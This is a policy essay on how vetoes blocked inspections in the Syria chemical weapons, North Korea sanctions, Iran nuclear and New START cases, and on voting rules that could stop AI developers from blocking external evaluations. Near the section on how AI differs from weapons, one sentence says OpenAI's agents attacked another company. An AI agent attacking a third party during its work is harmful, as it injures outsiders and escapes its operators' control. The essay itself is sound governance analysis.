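In 2015 the UN Security Council set up the Joint Investigative Mechanism to find out who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria's civil war. Its staff came from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on such weapons. According to OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the investigators blamed the Syrian government or its forces for four attacks and Islamic State for others. One of the four was the April 2017 attack on the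 town of Khan Shaykhun with the nerve agent sarin.

The Council had to renew the investigators' mandate periodically, and any of its five permanent members could veto a renewal. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed a one-year renewal on 24 October 2017, two days before the investigators reported on Khan Shaykhun. The vote was 11 to 2 in favor, with two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*). Russia vetoed another one-year renewal on 16 November and a 30-day extension the next day, a few hours before the mandate expired. Twelve of the Council's 15 members voted for the extension (United Nations, *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism*, 2017).

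The mandate lapsed unless the Council renewed it, so Russia could end the investigation without any other member's support. Russia's proposal to continue the work on different terms won only four votes.

Russia said the investigators' methods were flawed because they hadn't visited the sites of attacks and couldn't show who had handled all the evidence. This criticism had some substance. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate* shows that China and Egypt also wanted more site visits, though China acknowledged that danger and the passage of time had prevented some. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, replied that Russia wanted reporting, "but not if it blames Syria". The last vote supports her reading, because Russia vetoed a 30-day extension that would have given the Council time to settle the argument about methods. Egypt, which had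 abstained the day before, voted for the extension.

The OPCW's member states then took up the matter in their conference, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 they decided to create a new team to identify attackers. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives the vote as 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions. The team began work in June 2019, 19 months after the old mandate ended.

Attacks continued in the meantime. In March 2019 an OPCW fact-finding mission concluded that someone had used chemical weapons in Douma in April 2018, but it had no mandate to assign blame, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. The new team blamed the Syrian air force in January 2023, nearly five years after the attack.

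### What the new team could do without entering Syria

President Bashar al-Assad's government refused to let the team into Syria, and the team had no power to compel anyone to hand over evidence. In its fifth report, OPCW (2026), the team still found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine in an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The attack injured 35 people whom the team could name and affected dozens more.

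The OPCW had held the cylinder since April 2017, so investigators could examine it in the Netherlands. They considered 53 witness statements, studied satellite images and had an expert simulate more than 40,000 possible paths for the falling cylinder. They also tested the claim that someone had planted an old cylinder to incriminate the government.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government gave the team documents the following September, the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the team's investigations. The team could now enter the country, but security and logistical problems kept it from reaching Kafr Zeita before it finished. Its experts thought a visit would probably have revealed little after so many years.

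By January 2026 the team had attributed six attacks to Assad's forces, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. The team could not formally find that Syria had broken the treaty, because only the OPCW's member states can decide that. Those states had created the team by majority vote, which did not persuade the states that voted against it. Russia's delegate told the Security Council in June 2026 that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself".

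Entry mattered much more for checking whether Syria had declared all its chemical weapons. Syria joined the ban in 2013, and the OPCW confirmed that all 27 production facilities Syria declared and the chemicals it had sent abroad were destroyed. But inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration. They raised 26 issues and had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

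That month, with the new government's help, inspectors visited several suspicious sites that Assad's government had never declared and found dozens of bombs and rockets. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The OPCW had information about more than 100 other places that may have been involved.

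OPCW head Fernando Arias said the discovery confirmed that the old government had "unsuccessfully attempted to mislead" his staff, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. "Unsuccessfully" overstates what the inspectors achieved. They had correctly doubted the declaration since 2014, but knowing it was incomplete didn't tell them which buildings to search, and Assad kept the weapons for as long as he held power.

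Witnesses and whoever carried the cylinder could take the evidence about Kafr Zeita out of Syria. But the undeclared bombs stayed where the army had put them, so only a search could find them.

Since the change of government, Syria has destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). It has also submitted about 100,000 documents, according to Jeles's report for the state news agency, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (2026). But even a willing government can't always give inspectors what they need. In early 2026 the Syrian army was investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and fighting in the region forced the inspectors to leave for several weeks.

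### Russia ends the panel on North Korea

Russia also used its veto against the panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. The Security Council created the eight-member panel in 2009 and had to renew its mandate every year, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* explains. Russia vetoed the renewal on 28 March 2024. Lederer (2024) reports that thirteen members voted for it and China abstained, and that Russia had repeatedly agreed to the monitoring in the past.

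Russia's veto ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea weeks after the monitoring panel said it was looking into reported arms transfers between the two countries (Bottollier-Depois, 2024). Russia's ambassador said the panel added nothing of value and played along with the West (China Daily, 2024). In a joint statement, the United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain called the veto an attempt to silence investigations into violations by North Korea "and by Russia itself" (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, 2024).

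The UN sanctions on North Korea stayed in force. A state that traded with North Korea would still be breaking them, but the UN no longer had a panel of experts to investigate and report the violation.

In October 2024 the United States, Japan, South Korea and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do similar work. Its first report, in May 2025, was about military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Russia could not block the report because it had no vote in the group.

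The new team probably lost less access than the OPCW's investigators did, because the UN panel had also worked from outside North Korea. The panel relied on shipping data, satellite images and information from governments, and the 11 countries could still share much of that. But they couldn't replace the panel's authority. The Security Council had asked every UN member to cooperate with the panel, which included a Russian and a Chinese expert. A government that distrusts the United States can more easily dismiss a report by that country and its allies than one that a Russian expert also worked on.

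### Iran rejects inspectors, then inspections

Iran blocked inspections of its own nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspects them under a safeguards agreement from the 1970s. Iran has to admit inspectors, but it may object to particular people.

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said Iran had removed about a third of the most experienced group working there, including experts on uranium enrichment. He condemned the decision but accepted that Iran's agreement with the agency formally allowed it. If a state's repeated refusals hinder inspections, the agency can take the matter to its board of governors, but the board can't make the state accept any inspector.

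The agency could send other inspectors, so the number of visits didn't have to fall. The loss of experience is difficult to measure, but an inspector who has spent years studying the same enrichment plant may notice a change that a newcomer would miss.

Iran went much further after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Its parliament passed a law that suspended cooperation with the agency and required Iran's Supreme National Security Council to approve future inspections. The inspectors left in early July. Before the attacks, the agency had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

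In September 2025 Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections, and inspectors visited some undamaged sites. Iran abandoned the agreement that autumn, after UN sanctions returned. In November the agency reported that it had been unable to check the highly enriched uranium for five months. Satellites could show vehicles at a tunnel entrance, but not whether the uranium was still inside.

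Iran had a reason to refuse even if it had no plan to build a bomb. An inspection that located the uranium would also have shown Israel and the United States where to strike next. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts that inspections will fail in this situation. Iran's refusal, like Iraq's, was weak evidence of its intentions. But more was at stake than in Iraq before the 2003 war, because inspectors had already seen Iran's uranium and knew how much there was.

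No group of states could set up a substitute for the IAEA inside Iran. Other states had intelligence and satellite images, but they couldn't use these to weigh a container of uranium.

### New START loses its inspections

The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. In some inspections, inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, while covers hid the warheads' design. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections under the treaty.

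The United States and Russia did all the inspecting under the New START treaty themselves, so either could stop inspections on its territory by refusing. For about nine years neither did, probably because a country that refused would have lost access to the other's bases. In March 2020 they agreed to pause inspections because of the pandemic.

In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia declined to resume inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States. It complained that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching American sites. The following February, it suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sharing data on its forces, although it promised to respect the treaty's limits. The United States later withheld its own data in response.

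Each country could still use its national technical means, including satellites, to count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but satellites can't see how many warheads are on a missile. The US State Department judged that Russia hadn't gone far above the limits, but it could no longer confirm that Russia had stayed at or below 1,550 warheads. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Its ban on hiding weapons from the other side's satellites expired too, which weakened the legal protection for the remaining method of verification.

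### Who inspects whom

The Security Council, the IAEA and New START organised inspections in very different ways. *Who Watches?* and two companion studies looked for patterns across many more agreements, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. Small teams produced all three at a research event in April 2026, where they had two days to work with the data. The studies count what treaty texts provide for and don't measure whether states complied or whether inspections took place.

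*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. Of the 61 mechanisms in agreements between two parties, 58 (95%) had the parties inspect each other, as in New START. In agreements with more than two parties, 53% of mechanisms had the parties inspect each other, 26% used the treaty's own organisation, and 21% used an existing outside body.

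The treaties assigned institutions nine of the 13 challenge inspection mechanisms, but only 21% of mechanisms overall. Negotiators may have thought that an accuser's own inspectors would look biased. With only 13 examples, though, a few treaties could account for the whole pattern.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that states tend not to use their right to demand a challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspected violator. They want an AI treaty to start inspections automatically when monitors detect unusual computing, so that no government has to make an accusation.

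An automatic trigger for inspections would help where governments are afraid to accuse. It wouldn't have helped much in Syria, where investigators had already blamed the government and Russia ended their mandate anyway. Someone must also still let inspectors in, so the trigger would work best in a treaty that automatically penalized refusal, as MIRI's power-off rule tries to do.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means, and all seven against concealment, were in two-party agreements. MIRI's draft would put both duties in a treaty with many members, which has no precedent in the database. Institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. For example, the IAEA's cameras and seals can keep recording between visits, but someone eventually has to go in and check them, as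 with state A's data centre.

Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments begin with two-party arrangements to oversee AI laboratories and build an international inspectorate over time. That may be sensible, but the 95% figure only shows how pairs of states usually arranged inspections. They might have chosen that arrangement because it worked, or because two rivals couldn't agree on anyone else to inspect them.

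### A score for verification

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, tried to measure how demanding each agreement's verification is. Their score runs from 0 to 100 and combines six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms (weight 2.0)
- how deep the inspectors' access goes (2.0)
- whether inspections start automatically or a party can delay or reject them (1.5)
- how many stages of a weapon's life the mechanisms cover (1.5)
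- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties (a lower weight)
- whether the agreement has provisions on national technical means (a lower weight)

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union could demand a lot from each other because they had similar weapons and a similar interest in inspections.

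| Agreement | Score | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Expired in 2009; New START followed |
| New START | 56.84 | Inspections stopped in 2020; expired in 2026 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty of 1987 | 53.74 | Ended in 2019 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 | The United States left in 2018 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.47 | The United States and Russia have left |
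| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | In force, without routine inspections |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | In force |

The three agreements with the lowest scores in the table have survived, and the four with the highest have not. Eight agreements are too few to establish a rule, and START I ended because its term expired. Still, members have fewer reasons to leave a treaty that requires little of them.

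New START exposes a weakness in the score. It ranks second in the table, yet there were no inspections for nearly six of its 15 years. Because the score adds the six variables together, a right to refuse inspections removes only some of an agreement's points. If the two lower weights were 1.0 each, making every inspection refusable would lower the score by at most 17 points out of 100. In practice, a refusal can make every other provision worthless at that site, however deep the promised access was. Multiplying by the chance that inspectors actually get in would reflect this better, although nobody could determine that chance from a treaty's text.

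Wan and colleagues conclude that depth of access and automatic triggers deserve priority because they help determine whether verification can work when cheating is most likely. For AI, however, they expect governments to settle for reports and triggers, since deep access to models and training data is harder to obtain and justify. This forecast is plausible, but such an arrangement would leave monitors in much the same position as the OPCW before 2025, which could see that a declaration had gaps but could not fill them.

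### How AI differs from weapons

Chemical inspectors have had to judge purpose as well as substance. The cylinder at Kafr Zeita was an ordinary industrial one, and the ban covers chlorine, a common chemical, only when someone means to use it as a weapon. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore draw the contrast with AI a little too sharply when they point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Still, chemical inspectors can send a sample to a laboratory to learn what it is. Nobody can learn what a model can do just by looking at its weights, so AI inspectors would need the kinds of testing access that developers now limit.

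AI also changes faster than chemical weapons. The procedures chemical inspectors have used since 1997 still largely work, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of AI progress at six to 24 months. On that estimate, AI could have gone through as many as three cycles in the 19 months it took to replace the investigators in Syria. The finding on Kafr Zeita may still help a court convict someone even though it came more than nine years after the attack, but a finding about a nine-year-old AI model would come far too late to stop anyone from using it.

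In 2025 and 2026 OPCW inspectors took samples from decaying barrels buried in Syrian soil and found chemical warfare agents. Evidence about AI may not last as long, because a developer can delete a model and its training records in an afternoon. If an AI system attacks another company, as OpenAI's agents did, the victim will have its own logs, so investigators might reconstruct the attack from outside much as they did at Kafr Zeita. They would have no such outside evidence for an undeclared model that had never left the developer's servers.

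Rejecting individual inspectors, as Iran did, would probably do even more damage to AI inspections. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also requires its inspectors to leave after seven years. An AI agency with similar pay and rules might have only a handful of people who understood the newest systems.

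The most advanced AI models belong to private companies. Arms treaties bind states, but they have also allowed inspections of private companies. For 13 years under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah owned by Hercules, a private company. OPCW inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants. In such cases the state consents in the treaty and uses its own law to make the company cooperate.

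Hercules made missile parts for the American government, however, and had little reason to fight its customer. An AI developer sells mostly to the public and other businesses, and could resist inspectors in court while its government assured other states that it was doing its best. Foreign governments would struggle to tell whether the company was acting alone. A government could also block inspections of a willing company, for example by classifying a model it used for military work. An AI treaty would therefore face two possible vetoes at each laboratory, while New START faced only one at each missile base.

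## Which decision rules prevent one party from blocking access?

The simplest way to remove a veto is to require fewer votes. The table applies three voting rules to the five parties in the biosecurity example: the developer, the evaluator, the owner of some test questions, the cloud host and a government. Each party agrees to 90% of tests and decides independently, except where a column heading says otherwise.

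| Votes needed | No exceptions | One party always refuses | Two parties always refuse | Two parties always vote together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 59% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Four of five | 92% | 66% | 0% | 87% |
| Three of five | 99% | 95% | 73% | 97% |

Requiring four of five votes instead of all five helps a lot when different parties refuse at different times. It helps much less when one party always refuses, because the other four must then all agree. If each of them independently agrees 90% of the time, all four agree 66% of the time. Two parties that always refuse can block all access under a four-of-five rule, and three can do so under a three-of-five rule.

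The main weakness of a threshold rule is that voters with shared interests may vote as a bloc. A cloud host may own shares in the developer, or be the developer. Google was both host and developer in the 2026 enclave trial, so it would have held two of the five votes. The people who write the rule need to work out how many independent interests the voters represent before they choose a threshold.

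A consent rule could also exclude the developer being inspected from the vote, but this achieves nothing unless the rule also lowers the threshold. If access still requires four votes, the other four parties must all agree, just as if the developer had voted no. If three of those four votes were enough, access would go ahead 95% of the time.

A threshold rule can also be unfair to a party that has one vote but would suffer most of the harm. For example, three parties that would lose nothing from a leak might approve a test that exposes a university's unpublished data. And a developer can still block a test by refusing to load its model, unless other parties already hold the keys to a deposited copy.

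### A vote to stop an inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, access goes ahead unless enough parties vote to stop it. Any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to cancel the inspection, which requires a three-quarter majority of all its members. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision, according to the text of Article IX in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*.

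A three-quarters majority of the 41-member Council is 31 votes. If both states sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote against the inspection to stop it, so it goes ahead if any nine of them do not vote against it.

If everybody votes, a reversed default works like a low threshold. In a group of five, requiring four objections to block access has the same effect as requiring two votes to allow it. The rules differ when some members don't vote, because those members count against access under an ordinary threshold and for it under a reversed default. This matters because governments often abstain to avoid offending anyone. When the OPCW's members voted in 2018 to create a team to identify attackers in Syria, 26 abstained.

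The convention also limits how long the inspected state can argue. The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It may dispute the boundary of the site, but it must bring the inspectors there within 36 hours of their arrival. Negotiations at the site end after 72 hours. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the final deadline for access as 108 hours after the inspectors enter the country.

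Four and a half days is enough time to remove evidence, so the inspectors may watch the exits and check departing vehicles, but they may not search people who leave or their private cars. This exception does little harm when the evidence is large chemical tanks. At an AI company, however, an employee could carry a model's weights out in a pocket, and someone could delete the originals. An AI version of the rule would have to require the developer to preserve its models and records from the moment of the request.

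### Why nobody has asked for one

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) described the idea as "uncharted territory" more than two decades after the treaty took effect. Fear of such inspections may have deterred some states from cheating. But that can't explain why no member requested one in Syria, where the OPCW doubted the government's declaration for a decade and dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets later turned up.

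Even with the veto removed, some government still has to make the accusation and supply the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal how its spies obtained it. Afterwards, the Council reviews whether that government abused its right to request an inspection, and can consider making it pay some of the cost. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state will claim to be innocent, even if it moved the weapons just before they arrived.

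Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that the accuser may also fear retaliation from the suspect's allies. Russia could not have stopped an inspection of Syria with its one vote in the Council, but it could have punished the accuser in a trade negotiation or at the UN.

Governments also have milder options. They can ask the Council to obtain an explanation from another state, which must reply within ten days, and they can ask for a group of experts if the answer is poor. According to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, the OPCW has successfully dealt with various failures to carry out the treaty, using methods ranging from informal clarification to technical assistance. Those methods suit a government that has made a mistake or lacks trained staff, but they did not help to find bombs that Assad's government wanted to keep.

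The United States partly restored the veto in its own law. Its 1998 act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the treaty does not contain. If the United States demanded an inspection of another country, others could ask whether it would accept one itself.

Even if someone had requested an inspection, Assad's officials could have turned the inspectors back at the airport. Other states can punish an open breach of the treaty like that more easily than a lawful refusal, but the inspectors still would not have got into the building.

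### Thirty votes and 44 signatures

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban the underground tests that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out. An inspection would start only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council voted for it within 96 hours of a request. The text published by CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing to run the treaty, excludes the accuser and the accused from voting.

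With this threshold, abstentions can stop an inspection. If 28 members vote for it, five vote against and 16 abstain, the inspection does not go ahead. Under the chemical weapons rule, the same vote would easily allow it.

Once an inspection has begun, it continues by default. The team sends a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection stops only if a majority of the Council, 26 members, votes within 72 hours to end it. The team needs fresh approval, also by 26 votes, to drill into the ground or to stay beyond 60 days.

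AI evaluations could use the same arrangement. The evaluator could finish the agreed work unless a majority of an outside board objected, but would need the board's approval to investigate more deeply.

Nobody has used these voting rules, because the treaty is not in force. It takes effect only after it is ratified by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors in the mid-1990s. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which left nine of the 44 ratifications missing. The United States and China had signed but never ratified, and India had never signed. By not ratifying, any one of the nine can block the whole inspection system, including inspections of countries that ratified long ago.

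The chemical weapons treaty needed only 65 ratifications, from any states, to take effect. It had them by late 1996, so it was set to take effect the following April with or without the United States. The US Senate approved it five days before that date. If the United States had stayed out, it would have lost a say in setting up the new organisation and some of its trade in chemicals. An AI treaty that required ratification by every country with a large data centre before taking effect would lose this way of pressing reluctant countries to join.

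The test-ban treaty's monitoring stations work even though the treaty is not in force, and they have detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. But the treaty's organisation still can't send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor.

### The accused country and the trade judges

Trade bodies have more experience of removing a veto, because their members bring disputes every year. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that came before the World Trade Organization (WTO), a country could complain that another had broken the rules. But all members had to accept both the creation of a panel to judge the case and the panel's report, so the accused country could block either one. *Introduction: Anatomy of the WTO Impasse* describes this as a weakness that many people saw in the system.

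Since 1995, WTO members have needed a consensus to prevent a dispute panel, rather than to create one. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* defines consensus as no member at the meeting formally objecting, so the country that asked for the panel can always stop the others from rejecting it. The accused country can delay the panel by one meeting.

The United States used that delay on 24 November 2026, when it objected to Brazil's request for a panel on two new American duties, of 25% and 12.5%, on Brazilian goods, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again at a later meeting, an American objection won't be enough to block the panel.

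The accused country also can't stall by disputing who sits on the panel. If the two sides don't agree on its members within 20 days, either side can ask the WTO's Director-General to appoint the members.

The same rules set up an Appellate Body of seven judges, who serve four-year terms and hear appeals in groups of three. The negotiators kept the old kind of consensus for appointing them, so every member has to accept each appointment, and no official can fill the seats if they don't. The United States began refusing appointments, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a new appeal.

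Losing countries got their veto back when the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. When a country appeals, the WTO can't adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over, and the appeal can't finish while the body has no judges. Lester says in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* that countries have appealed most panel reports "into the void". The United States did so in February 2026 after losing a case about tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). In November, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats, and the United States refused again.

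The United States has a substantive objection to the judges' rulings, which it says created rights and obligations that members never agreed to. It lists 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) says that U.S. "fundamental concerns" remain unaddressed. A losing country had no realistic way to block an appeal ruling, since the winner would have had to agree. Blocking appointments was one of the few vetoes left to a member unhappy with the judges. A legislature that takes away a developer's veto over evaluations should expect similar resistance, and might reduce it by giving developers a way to challenge bad rulings.

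### A substitute for those who want one

In 2020 a group of WTO members set up their own appeals system, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. The WTO's rules already allowed two countries to settle a dispute by arbitration if both agreed. Members of the arrangement agree in advance to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves (Pauwelyn 2023, *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*).

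By March 2026 the MPIA had 61 members and had resolved only two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The Director-General argued that its main achievement was its members' promise not to block rulings by appealing to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists China, Japan, Britain and the European Union as members, but not the United States.

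Brazil also belongs to the arrangement, but that won't help it in its new dispute because the United States hasn't joined. If a panel rules against the American duties, the United States can still appeal to a court that has no judges. A group of AI developers could likewise promise one another to accept neutral evaluators. That promise would have some value, but the developer that most needed an evaluation might not have joined.

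The WTO's panels still have some value without an appeals court. Over two years, members brought 22 new disputes, adopted five panel reports without an appeal and settled eight other cases themselves. Every member also receives a panel's findings before the loser appeals. Because countries lost their veto over panels, they can no longer stop a panel from examining their conduct, though they can still keep its ruling from taking legal effect by appealing.

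### Sanctions that returned by default

The UN Security Council found a way around its permanent members' vetoes in 2015, when it lifted its sanctions on Iran in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran cheated.

Resolution 2231 therefore had the Council vote on keeping sanctions lifted rather than on restoring them. If a state that took part in the nuclear deal complained of "significant non-performance", the old sanctions returned unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia could veto a new resolution to impose sanctions, but its veto could not stop the old ones from returning. France, for example, could complain and then veto any resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.

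The United States tried this in August 2020, although it had left the deal two years earlier. Nearly all the other Council members said it no longer had the right to complain. The dispute became about that right rather than Iran's compliance, and the Council took no action.

Britain, France and Germany, which had not left the deal, complained on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to do so would have expired. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, short of the nine needed, so nobody had to use a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

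The mechanism worked as designed, but it did not get inspectors to Iran's uranium. Iran made the Cairo agreement on inspections during the 30 days when sanctions were threatened, and abandoned it after they returned. The threat seems to have produced more access than the sanctions themselves. Russia and China also called the restoration legally invalid, and sanctions are much weaker when two large trading partners reject them.

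This design replaces a veto with a power that may be just as open to abuse, because one state can trigger the penalty and the accused state's allies can't stop it. Under an AI version, a developer's permission to sell a model could lapse after 30 days of refused access unless an outside board voted to extend it. The power-off rule in MIRI's draft treaty applies a similar approach to chips. Under either rule, someone would first need to confirm that the developer had refused access.

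The same idea could have kept the investigation in Syria going. If its mandate had continued unless the Security Council voted to end it, Russia could have stopped it only with nine votes and no Western veto.

### Agreeing in advance, and agreeing by silence

States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention agree in advance to admit challenge inspectors. This consent is easier to get than consent to a particular inspection, because nobody yet knows who will be under suspicion. A developer might similarly accept a duty to admit evaluators when it signs a cloud contract or registers a model, and come to dislike that duty only when a test threatens a launch.

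A party that has consented can still obstruct the process by not replying, so many rules let the process continue without a reply. At the WTO, if a country doesn't answer a request for talks within ten days, the complainant can ask for a panel without holding them. If neither side comments on a panel's draft report by the deadline, the draft becomes final.

Under the test-ban treaty, a technical change, such as adding a monitoring station, would count as approved if the Council recommends it and no state objects within 90 days. A single objection would not defeat the change but send it to a conference of all the members, where two thirds of those voting could approve it. A single negative vote would, however, defeat an amendment to the treaty's main text.

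A developer's silence is a poor basis for any step that can't be undone, because the request may have gone to the wrong email address. Silence shouldn't entitle an evaluator to a copy of the developer's weights, but it could reasonably allow the evaluator to begin a test on the developer's own machines, which the developer could pause the next morning by explaining the mistake.

If the developer does object, a neutral person or body could decide whether the objection is valid, under its own deadline. Letting the developer decide would restore its veto, and letting the evaluator decide would ignore the developer's legitimate secrets. But the parties can disable a neutral body by refusing to appoint anyone to it, as the WTO shows. Under the WTO's rules for panels, an outside official makes the appointment if the parties don't, but its rules for appeals have no such provision. Members could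 also stay in office until someone replaces them.

### What the inspected party may cover up

An inspected party will object less to losing its veto if managed access lets it protect its secrets. Under the chemical weapons treaty, for example, a state may remove papers from desks, cover equipment, and limit sample analysis to checking whether banned chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

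In return, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to show in some other way that what it has covered isn't part of a violation. It might lift one corner of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

Several of these measures would work for AI. An enclave could report only whether a model passed a test, just as a laboratory can report only whether a sample contains sarin. A developer could also let inspectors choose 10 of its last 50 training runs at random. If five of the 50 broke the rules, the inspectors would have a 69% chance of picking at least one. If only one did, the chance would be 20%, so random selection is a poor way to find a single hidden project.

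The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state, for example, to log off its computers before inspectors enter. At an AI company, the evidence is on the computers, so copying this rule word for word would let the developer hide it.

"Every reasonable effort" is also vague, and a party that tries hard but proves nothing may have met its obligation. The inspectors' main protection is their final report, which must assess how much access and cooperation they received. If a state covers too much, the report will at least put that on record, and the Executive Council must review the report. Apollo's right to report that OpenAI declined to confirm a fact works similarly.

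The inspected party also worries about what inspectors might work out from the things they are allowed to see. Daley wants AI monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected party can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state, which could combine the permitted data with satellite images, hiring records and scientific publications.

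### Inspections that nobody has to request

If inspections were triggered automatically, governments would not have to accuse anyone. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose triggers based on a global network that would monitor power-grid data, semiconductor exports, patterns in cloud service use, and voluntary company reports. States could still request inspections, and the most important facilities would also get routine visits.

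The test-ban treaty doesn't go this far. A state may base an inspection request on the monitoring network's data, but it still has to make the request itself, and 30 other states have to support it.

Whoever sets the trigger would decide how often it prompts an inspection. With 500 sites and a false alarm at 1% of them each month, inspectors would make 60 unnecessary visits a year. Operators would have some reason to complain, and would press for a less sensitive trigger. A government that wanted to protect one site could then get its way by arguing for a higher threshold in a technical committee, without ever refusing an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues list calibrating the triggers as work still to be done.

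The network would also miss many violations, because voluntary reports are easy to withhold and a violator that kept its power use normal would not set off an alarm. An automatic trigger seems most useful where the signal is hard to fake and the operator has little control over it, as with readings from a power company's own meters.

### A developer objects to a test of its weights

These designs work better together than separately, because each leaves a gap that another can partly close. Suppose a law requires developers to register their most capable models and sets up a board of five independent experts. The biosecurity team wants to train a new model further on its own data, to see whether this brings out dangerous abilities. The developer objects that the test would expose its weights to theft. The request might go as follows, with deadlines invented for the example:

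1. **Day 0.** The model scores above a set level on a routine biology test, which triggers the deeper one. Nobody has to accuse the developer, which accepted this rule when it registered the model. It must now preserve every version of the model and all the relevant records.
2. **Day 5.** The developer has to reply by now, or the test will go ahead on its own machines. It replies in time and explains its fear of theft.
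3. **Day 7.** The board can stop the test if four of its five members vote against it. Two do, so the test goes ahead. Neither the developer nor the team has a vote.
4. **Day 12.** The developer offers to run the team's questions in an enclave and release only the scores. The team replies that questions alone won't answer what it is asking. A neutral engineer rules that the further training must take place, but inside the enclave, and that the developer may hide the model's architecture.
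5. **Day 15.** The test is due to begin. If the developer won't load the model, its permission to sell the model lapses in 30 days unless the board votes to extend it.
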